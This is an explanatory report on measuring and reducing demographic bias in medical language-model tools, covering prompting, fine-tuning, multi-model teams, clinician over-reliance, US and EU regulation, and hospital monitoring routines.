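Results for income look better on average but vary just as much. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, wrote two epilepsy cases, each with a rich and a poor version, and told six models to disregard irrelevant facts. This instruction reduced the overall gap in correct diagnoses between the rich and poor versions from 45 to 27 points. The gap vanished for Gemini 3 Pro but grew for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rich patient was also a man from Texas and the poor one an undocumented woman from Mexico, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of income alone.

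Asking a model to consider equity can lead it to add demographic details to a case that had none. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, gave 47 models 2,000 medical questions, 500 from each of four public sets, with and without such an instruction. The instruction raised the share of answers that included a demographic detail missing from the question from 0.7% to 33.1%. A neutral sentence of the same length had far less effect. The rate ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording. It was highest, at 49% on average, in the group of models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

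Most of these additions were harmless remarks about populations, but in 2.4% of answers the added detail changed the option the model chose, almost always to a wrong one. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a painless inflammation of the thyroid under the other prompts, but with the equity sentence it discussed disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women" and chose a different thyroid disease. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, so some of the changed answers must have been wrong already, or other answers must have improved. A hospital can avoid the problem by asking for the specific behaviour it wants, such as the same pain relief for the same injury, and leaving general appeals to equity out of the prompt.

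### Supplying the base rate

If a model's demographic prior is wrong, the hospital can supply the right one in the prompt. It would include the disease rate for people of the patient's age, sex and population, with the rate's source and date, and instruct the model not to adjust again for age, sex or population. In the lupus example, the rate would be 0.18% for a woman and 0.02% for a man.

This is the only easy option that tries to keep the useful part of a prior, but it has had little testing. Young and Matthews suggest a similar approach for triage, anchoring the model to how often each level of urgency occurs, but leave it for future work. When Zeng and Zhang gave a small model made-up risk estimates, its answers moved a long way towards them. This is indirect evidence that a model would use a supplied rate, but also that it would probably follow a wrong or outdated one. A model might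 also count the patient's sex twice, once in the supplied rate and once from its own associations. A rate taken from records that understate a group's illness would carry that error into the model's answers.

In a more cautious design, the model would estimate only how strongly the findings point to the disease (the likelihood ratio), using notes with the demographics removed. Ordinary software would then combine that estimate with the base rate by Bayes' rule, which would make the adjustment for the base rate visible and easy to correct. The design would still need testing, because models may be poor at estimating likelihood ratios and the same finding can mean different things in men and women.

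### Step-by-step reasoning and voting

Asking a model to reason before answering takes more computing time but requires no medical data. The best-known evidence for this approach comes from radiology. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues started with 330 diagnostic puzzles published in the journal *Radiology* between 1998 and 2024. They removed 44 about diseases with a strong sex difference and wrote eight versions of each of the other 286, one for each combination of sex and racial or ethnic group (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White).

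GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version from a written description of the images and, separately, from the images themselves. Each model did this three times with each of three prompts, for 123,552 responses in all. Three radiologists marked the answers, and a diagnosis counted as correct if at least two accepted it. With written descriptions, GPT-5 was right about 81% of the time and the other two about 55%. With the images, GPT-5 was right about 50% of the time and the other two about 26%.

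The researchers then looked for significant differences in accuracy between groups.

| Prompt | Comparisons | Significant differences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96 | 10 | 4.8 |
| "Repeat ten times and reconcile" | 96 | 4 | 4.8 |
| "Think step by step" | 96 | 0 | 4.8 |

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased and that step-by-step prompting may reduce the bias. But they made 288 comparisons at the 5% significance threshold without correcting for multiple testing. They found 14 significant differences, about the number expected by chance if the models were unbiased.

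The zero doesn't show that the bias was removed, either. Even unbiased models would be expected to produce some significant differences by chance. If the 96 tests were independent, such models would produce none about once in 140 tries. A count of zero is more likely than that because the tests overlap, since an unlucky run for one group affects its comparisons with all the others, and because there were three prompts to choose from.

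A gap can also stop being statistically significant without getting any smaller. With step-by-step prompting and images, Gemini was right for 26.9% of Asian women and 24.7% of Black women. Its odds of being right were 12% higher for Asian women, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11). With the repeat-and-reconcile prompt and written descriptions, Claude's odds were only 10% higher for Asian men than for Black men, but that difference was significant (*p* = 0.02). To claim that a prompt reduces bias, a study has to test whether the same gap shrank when the prompt changed. The firmest conclusion from this study is that none of its significant gaps exceeded four percentage points with any prompt.

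The second prompt asked the model to repeat the process ten times within a single answer, which isn't real voting. Real voting means sending the prompt several times and taking the most common answer. That reduces random variation, but it can widen a bias. Suppose a model recommends a scan 60% of the time for men and 40% of the time for women with the same findings. A majority vote of 11 runs will recommend it for 75% of men and 25% of women, so a 20-point gap becomes a 50-point one. In clear cases, voting narrows the gap instead. If the rates are 95% and 90%, the vote nearly eliminates the gap by recommending the scan for almost everyone. Zhao and colleagues had already used a majority vote of five runs to measure their original bias scores.

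Other studies of step-by-step prompts disagree with the radiology result and with each other. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, found smaller differences between groups on average when models saw worked examples with reasoning, although GPT-4 became less fair on one of the five kinds of pain they tested. In the triage test, step-by-step prompts reduced agreement with nurses in all five models and raised flip rates steeply in four. The fifth, Gemini, showed no bias against women, but only because it gave 93% of patients the highest level of urgency.

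Young and Matthews think that listing a patient's risks one by one pushes the models towards urgency. Software misreading the level in a long answer could also cause a collapse as complete as Gemini's, so an auditor who sees one should read some answers by hand. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* also reports that a step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy, by 2.5 to 7 points in four of six older models, though it concerns misleading beliefs that patients bring to the conversation.

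Many newer models reason before answering without being asked, so instructing them to do so may add little. Earlier tests of reasoning models also provide no evidence that this reasoning corrects their demographic assumptions.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It needs expertise, test data and either an open model or a company that offers the service. Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 *JAMA* questions, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The gap in accuracy between women and men narrowed from 1.6 to 1.0 points. The table shows the effect on accuracy gaps by ethnicity, measured against cases that mentioned no ethnicity.

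| Patient's ethnicity | Before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

Black patients went from having the best results to the worst, and the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 6.0 to 7.9 points. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. Still, anyone who checked only the gap between men and women would have concluded that the training had worked.

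Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used it to make answers to questions that mention race or sex resemble answers to questions that don't:

1. A second model, the teacher, answers a medical question that contains no demographic details.
2. Software picks a sex, race or ethnicity at random, and the teacher writes it into the question.
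3. The model being trained answers the new question twice.
4. Whichever answer is closer in meaning to the teacher's becomes the preferred one.
5. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

The last step minimises this quantity over all the questions:

loss = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂ − γ), where *r* = (β / answer length) × log *P*(answer | question)

Here *r*₁ belongs to the preferred answer and *r*₂ to the rejected one. The loss is small once the model assigns the preferred answer a higher probability by a margin γ, and β sets how strongly differences in probability affect the loss. Dividing by length stops the model from lowering the loss just by writing shorter answers.

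Poulain and colleagues report that this significantly reduced bias in small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They warn that developers must first remove questions for which demographics matter, such as questions about complications of pregnancy. This avoids training the model to ignore demographics on those questions, but a model trained only on cases where sex is irrelevant could still learn to ignore it everywhere, including in lupus. The method also treats the teacher's answers as correct. And a measure of similarity in meaning may hardly distinguish "give an opioid" from the opposite instruction, "do not give an opioid".

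The later studies by Young and Matthews, Horiuchi and colleagues, and Mardian and Liu all tested prompts rather than retraining. Prompting suits hospitals that rent a commercial model and can't change its weights, but preference training has not had a comparable test on newer and larger models. Researchers with an open model can also switch off its internal race features, though this made little difference on real notes.

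### Improving the data

Collecting better data is the slowest way to reduce bias, but it is the only one that corrects a wrong prior at its source. It helps most when we know exactly which data are missing. In genetics, for example, adding allele frequencies from just 114 people removed about a quarter of the false leads for East African patients, without any retraining.

A survey can correct label bias, but more records can't. Suppose a hospital's files show a disease in 6% of one group. The hospital tests 2,000 people from that group, whether or not a doctor suspected the disease, and finds it in 200, or 10%. Only 120 of those 200 have it on file, so the records include only 60% of cases. A survey like this is expensive, but the hospital can use the result to correct a base rate in a prompt without waiting for a model to be retrained.

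### A check that any fix must pass

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats a medical model's accuracy, the stability of its answers when demographics change, and stereotypes in its explanations as separate things to measure. A fix can improve one and damage another, so the auditor should run the same cases with and without it and set the acceptable margins beforehand. The fix passes only if all three of these hold:

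1. In cases where the demographic fact is irrelevant, the answers shift less than before.
2. In cases where it is relevant, the model is at least as accurate as before, and its probabilities still differ between groups by about the right amount.
3. No other group, including combinations such as Black women, has a new or wider gap.

For the first test, the auditor should estimate the change in the gap rather than count significant results before and after the fix. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the net shift was 4 points against women (80 changes one way and 40 the other). Suppose a fix cuts these numbers to 45 and 35, a shift of 1 point. The improvement is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 5.8 (treating the two sets of runs as independent). So 1,000 pairs are barely enough to detect the effect of a fix that removes three-quarters of the bias. The auditor should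 also measure the rerun floor again, since a prompt that makes answers less stable will raise the flip rate by itself.

Researchers most often skip the second test. Horiuchi and colleagues left out diseases with a strong sex difference, Benkirane and colleagues left out pregnancy and women's health, and Young and Matthews left sex-linked complaints out of their pairs. These exclusions make sense when looking for unjustified differences, but a model that had lost the ability to use a patient's sex at all could still pass all three studies. The lupus example would reveal that loss. If the fixed model gives a man and a woman with the same rash and joint pain the same 9%, the fix has removed medical knowledge along with any bias.

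## Using the tool in the clinic: clinicians, rules and monitoring

A tool that passes every test in the laboratory can still cause harm in the clinic, because people act on its answers. Strong evidence eventually outweighs a wrong prior, but the tool's suggestion affects whether anyone collects that evidence.

Suppose a young woman with a clot in the veins of her brain sees her doctor about a headache and blurred vision. The doctor puts the chance of a clot at 4% and orders an urgent scan whenever that chance is above 1% (invented figures). The tool ranks a less urgent condition first, so the doctor lowers the estimate to 0.5% and sends her home without a scan. A positive scan with a likelihood ratio of 100 would have raised the chance of a clot to 81% from the doctor's original estimate, and to 33% even from the lowered one. The tool's mistake therefore prevented the scan that would have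 revealed it. If she never returns to the same hospital, her record will show no clot, and an audit that uses those records will count the tool's answer as correct.

### How clinicians respond to biased advice

Anchoring means staying too close to the first suggestion or number one sees, and automation bias means accepting a computer's advice over better evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found both in an experiment on AI-assisted pathology. The AI's suggestion influenced participants more under time pressure, which is a concern for emergency departments. Participants with more professional experience relied on the advice less, though that could also lead them to ignore good advice.

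Jabbour and colleagues ran the most useful trial for judging demographic priors, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites it as evidence of over-reliance. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians short cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They deliberately skewed some of the AI advice, for example by favouring pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had supposedly relied on. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how much the advice changed that figure, in percentage points.

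| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Skewed model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The skewed advice did far more harm than the standard advice did good, and the explanations didn't reliably help clinicians spot the skewed advice. Written explanations may be no safer. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations contained errors but still made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses.

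The wording of an AI tool's advice can strongly affect whether its bias changes clinicians' decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, the race and religion of the person in crisis made no difference to participants' decisions. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same algorithm only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. This suggests that a tool should describe what it detects and leave the choice of action to the clinician, although nobody knows whether the benefit would last through a busy shift.

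A tool's bias can also persist in people's decisions after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people sorted images in a simulated diagnostic task with help from an AI that made a systematic error. They kept making the same error after the help stopped. The participants weren't clinicians, who have more knowledge to draw on, but the result is a reason to check doctors' decisions after switching off a faulty tool.

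Good AI advice doesn't have to widen gaps between patients. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US doctors watched a video of an actor with chest pain, who was either a white man or a Black woman. They answered questions about the patient's care, read GPT-4's advice, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, which are similar gains. However, with only about 25 doctors per video, the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. It also can't show how doctors would respond to skewed advice, because the advice they received was evidently sound.

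An earlier study, *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, used the same videos to test clinicians without AI. They assessed the two patients' conditions about equally well, but recommended sending the white man to the emergency department in 22% of responses and the Black woman in only 14%. Clinicians who then exchanged answers with their peers ended with no significant gap, but those who reconsidered the case alone did not significantly reduce theirs. A second human opinion may therefore be a simple safeguard.

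*AI Consilium* summarises meta-analyses from 2026, which found that clinicians with a language model diagnose better on average than clinicians without one. The size of the benefit varies widely, though, and studies with disappointing results may be missing from the analyses. As a precaution, it is sensible for clinicians to write down their own list of diagnoses before they see the tool's. They can then compare the two lists, and the hospital has a record of how often the tool changed their minds.

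### Teams of models

Some newer systems use several models that discuss a case before giving one answer, in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also corrects bias. They took 120 real emergency cases from the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data and changed only the patient's stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one open model and worked as follows:

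1. Each copy rates the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and makes five other decisions, such as whether to order a scan.
2. The copies see some of each other's answers and revise their own, twice.
3. A final call to the model reads the five revised answers and commits to one decision.

Under the four arrangements, each copy could receive answers from all the others, only from its two neighbours in a ring, only from the one before it in a chain, or only through a central copy. Wang and colleagues ran each of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the Black version of the cases more urgent on average than the White version, and in the other three there was no difference.

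| Model | Single-model changes: Black version more urgent / White version more urgent | Team's average gap, in urgency levels | Single model's average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80 / 25 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 127 / 26 | 0.02–0.07 | 1.04 |
| MedGemma | 93 / 24 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.79 |
| Phi-4 | 63 / 26 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 | 99 / 11 | 0.04–0.06 | 1.01 |

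A gap of 0.05 means that changing the label from White to Black moves, on balance, about one patient in 20 up a level. The models' ordinary errors are much larger, averaging 0.7 to 1.0 levels against the urgency recorded at the hospital. The direction of the gap is still very consistent, even allowing for the use of the same 120 patients in all 60 runs.

Averaged over the 20 combinations in Wang and colleagues' study, the gap was 0.044 levels both before and after the copies communicated. Wang and colleagues emphasise that, for every model, the gap stayed the same or grew in at least one arrangement. But Mistral's gap already ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 across the four arrangements before any communication, and that spread must be chance because the arrangement couldn't yet have had any effect. The study is therefore good evidence that discussion doesn't remove the bias, but weak evidence about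 which arrangement makes it worse.

In one case, three of the five copies first rated the Black version a level more urgent than the White version. The other two rated both versions the same, then changed their answers to match the majority, making the team unanimous. Anyone reading either version alone would see a confident, reasonable decision. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models write out their reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

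Telling the final model call to be fair, or removing race from what it read, changed the gap by only about 0.02 levels at most, because the copies' earlier ratings already contained the gap. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a version of the same patient with a different race. They report that this cut the gap by 67% to 94% when every copy could see the others, but that figure comes from comparing copies within a team. The team's final decision can't depend on the patient's stated race, because the team reads the same five versions whoever the patient is. Giving every copy a version with no stated race also achieves this with similar accuracy, and is simpler.

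A paired test on one model would have caught the racial lean, since each model showed it before joining a team. Reading one answer at a time would have missed it, and so would comparing accuracy, which was nearly identical for the two versions. But testing a single model can't measure what discussion adds. With Qwen3 and a central copy, discussion produced a gap in scans favouring men in ten cases that the model hadn't shown on its own. The gap was gone by the final decision, so no patient would have been affected, but another system might decide earlier. *Beyond Arrow’s Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), in which two models negotiate over hospital triage, also treats fairness as a property of the whole interaction. An auditor should run the paired test on the complete system the hospital will use.

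### Whether extra urgency is a benefit

A model that leans toward more urgent care for Black patients could offset some of the error in nurses' triage ratings if nurses underrate how urgent these patients' cases are. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that, in observational studies, Black and Hispanic patients get less urgent ratings than White patients with the same main complaint. It adds that unequal access to healthcare confounds these comparisons, so they can't show whether the nurses' ratings were wrong.

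Wang and colleagues reject this defence. They argue that care should depend on what a patient needs, and that treating patients more urgently than necessary takes up staff time and exposes them to tests and admissions they don't need. In a crowded department, moving one patient up the queue also makes somebody else wait longer.

The higher urgency for Black patients might also be defended as a medically justified prior, since some emergencies are more common in this group. For their sex comparison, Wang and colleagues chose cases in which sex was irrelevant, but they describe no such selection for race. However, the Hispanic version was also more urgent than the White version in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian version in 18. It is hard to think of a disease pattern that would justify all three differences. The word "White" may be lowering urgency as much as the other labels are raising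 it.

On this evidence, the shift is a misallocation. The experiment relabelled the same patients, so it can't be used to tell whether real Black patients are sicker than their notes suggest. If outcome data showed that they were, a hospital could add a correction of a known size and check it, rather than rely on an accidental one that could grow, disappear or reverse with the next version of the model.

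### US law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools". The text in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online edition of federal rules, defines these broadly enough to include both a chatbot and a paper flowchart. A hospital has three duties:

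1. It must not discriminate through its use of such tools (since July 2024).
2. It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (since May 2025).
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies (also since May 2025).

The regulation doesn't ban demographic inputs. In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), HHS's civil rights office explains that race will usually attract more scrutiny than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose. The office suggests asking vendors about inputs, testing whether the output varies with race or sex, auditing tools in real use and letting staff override them. It expects more from a large hospital than from a small practice.

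The second duty fits formulas better than language models. The race term in the old kidney equation is plainly an input that measures race, but the regulation doesn't specify whether the words "Black woman" in a doctor's note count as one. The algorithm that predicted patients' costs had no race input, so only the first duty would clearly apply to it. However, the civil rights office took a broad view in its letter, which gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a device that has no race input but can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin.

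In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity. The other provisions, including the one on decision support tools, remain in force (Federal Register, 2026). HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections on race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex.

Enforcement may still weaken. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, which means judging a policy by its unequal effects, even unintended ones. Section 1557 is enforced through the procedures of Title VI and other laws, so HHS may be less likely to pursue a hospital over a tool that does not use race but works worse for one racial group. The duties to identify and reduce risk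 are still in the regulation.

### EU law

The EU's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk, along with systems for emergency patient triage. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duties for triage systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act. Makers will have to examine their training and test data for bias, use sufficiently representative data, and design the system so that people can oversee it, with automation bias in mind. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs for particular groups. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its use, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason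 to think it presents a risk.

An auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects as sensitive data. The 2026 amendment allows makers and hospitals to process such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would suffice, under strict conditions on security, sharing and deletion. It doesn't require hospitals to run these checks.

The details could change again before 2028. The European Commission can reduce duties that duplicate the medical device rules, and Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a separate proposal that would make those rules the main framework for AI in medical devices. The Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. A hospital buying a system today would do better to write the group results, logs and right to suspend into its contract than to wait for the details to be final.

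### What makers disclose about groups

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of AI devices to report performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but guidance isn't binding. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* reports on a review of 24 dementia devices. The agency's public summaries gave results from outside data for only two of them, and published papers did so for ten. Race and ethnicity rarely appeared in either, and the reviewers found no justification for the gaps in 23 of the devices.

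In September 2026, Shannon Walston and colleagues published a review in *European Radiology* of studies of commercial radiology AI. Osaka Metropolitan University based its description of missing group results as a "systemic problem" on this review. AlphaGalileo's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* adds that studies have not become more likely to report results by group, despite years of calls to do so.

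Even the published figures may come from too few patients. Walston's team applied the Wilson interval, a way of calculating the uncertainty in a percentage, to studies of tuberculosis detection:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of patients, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a tool detects tuberculosis in 45 of 50 women who have it, the observed sensitivity is 90%, but the interval runs from 79% to 96%. In the review, 67% of the reported datasets were at risk of being too small to compare the sexes. A buyer should therefore ask about case numbers in the validation studies as well as in the training data.

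### A monitoring routine

Each time someone uses the tool, the hospital should log:

- the model version, prompt and settings
- the answer the clinician saw, including blanks and refusals
- the clinician's own leading diagnosis beforehand, at least for a random sample of patients
- the tests ordered, and whether the clinician followed the advice
- the final diagnosis, after enough time for a missed disease to show itself
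- the patient's age, sex and self-reported race or ethnicity, in a file separate from the prompt

The last two items are the hardest to get right. To find diseases that the tool missed, the hospital should contact a random sample of the patients sent home. It should compare age bands, sexes, the main local racial and ethnic groups, and a few combinations chosen in advance, such as older Black women. For each group, it should measure missed disease, false alarms, and how often clinicians overrule the tool. A genetics service should compare genetic ancestry groups and also measure the share of patients whose only finding is a variant of uncertain significance.

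Small gaps between groups take a long time to detect from real outcomes. Suppose the tool finds 90% of the people with a disease in one group. The table shows how many patients with the disease each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate in the other group. The last column assumes that the smaller group supplies 200 patients a month, 5% of whom have the disease.

| Sensitivity in the other group | Ill patients needed in each group | Time to collect them |
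|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 6 months |
| 80% | 200 | 20 months |
| 85% | 680 | Nearly 6 years |
| 88% | 3,840 | 32 years |

If the comparison group is very large, the smaller one needs fewer patients, about 125 instead of 200 in the second row. Pooling results with other hospitals that use the same version helps more. Testing the tool on a fixed set of paired cases is much quicker, since the hospital can rerun them in an afternoon whenever the vendor changes something. The hospital should both run these tests and monitor patient results, because paired cases can't reveal diseases that the tool misses in real patients.

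Checking often creates false alarms. If a hospital tests each month's new patients at the usual 5% threshold, even an unbiased tool has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year. A monthly threshold of 0.4% brings that down to about 5%. The hospital should set this threshold before launch, along with the largest gap it will tolerate and the responses to each finding:

| Finding | Response |
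|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model or prompt | Stop using the new version until it passes the paired tests |
| Biased advice may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Suspend use for similar patients during the investigation |
| The whole confidence interval for a gap lies beyond the tolerated limit | Suspend use for that disease or decision |
| The gap is beyond the limit but the interval includes zero | Add a second human opinion and collect more cases |
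| A group is too small to test | Have a clinician review every missed diagnosis in it |

Before suspending a tool solely because of a gap between groups, the hospital should compare its results with those of clinicians working without it. Suppose clinicians detect 70% of heart attacks in both sexes on their own, and the tool raises this to 95% in men and 85% in women. Switching it off would close the ten-point gap, but clinicians would miss another 15 of every 100 women having a heart attack. The hospital would do better to keep the tool, warn clinicians that it misses a larger share of heart attacks in women, and have them order the blood test for heart damage regardless of the tool's output.
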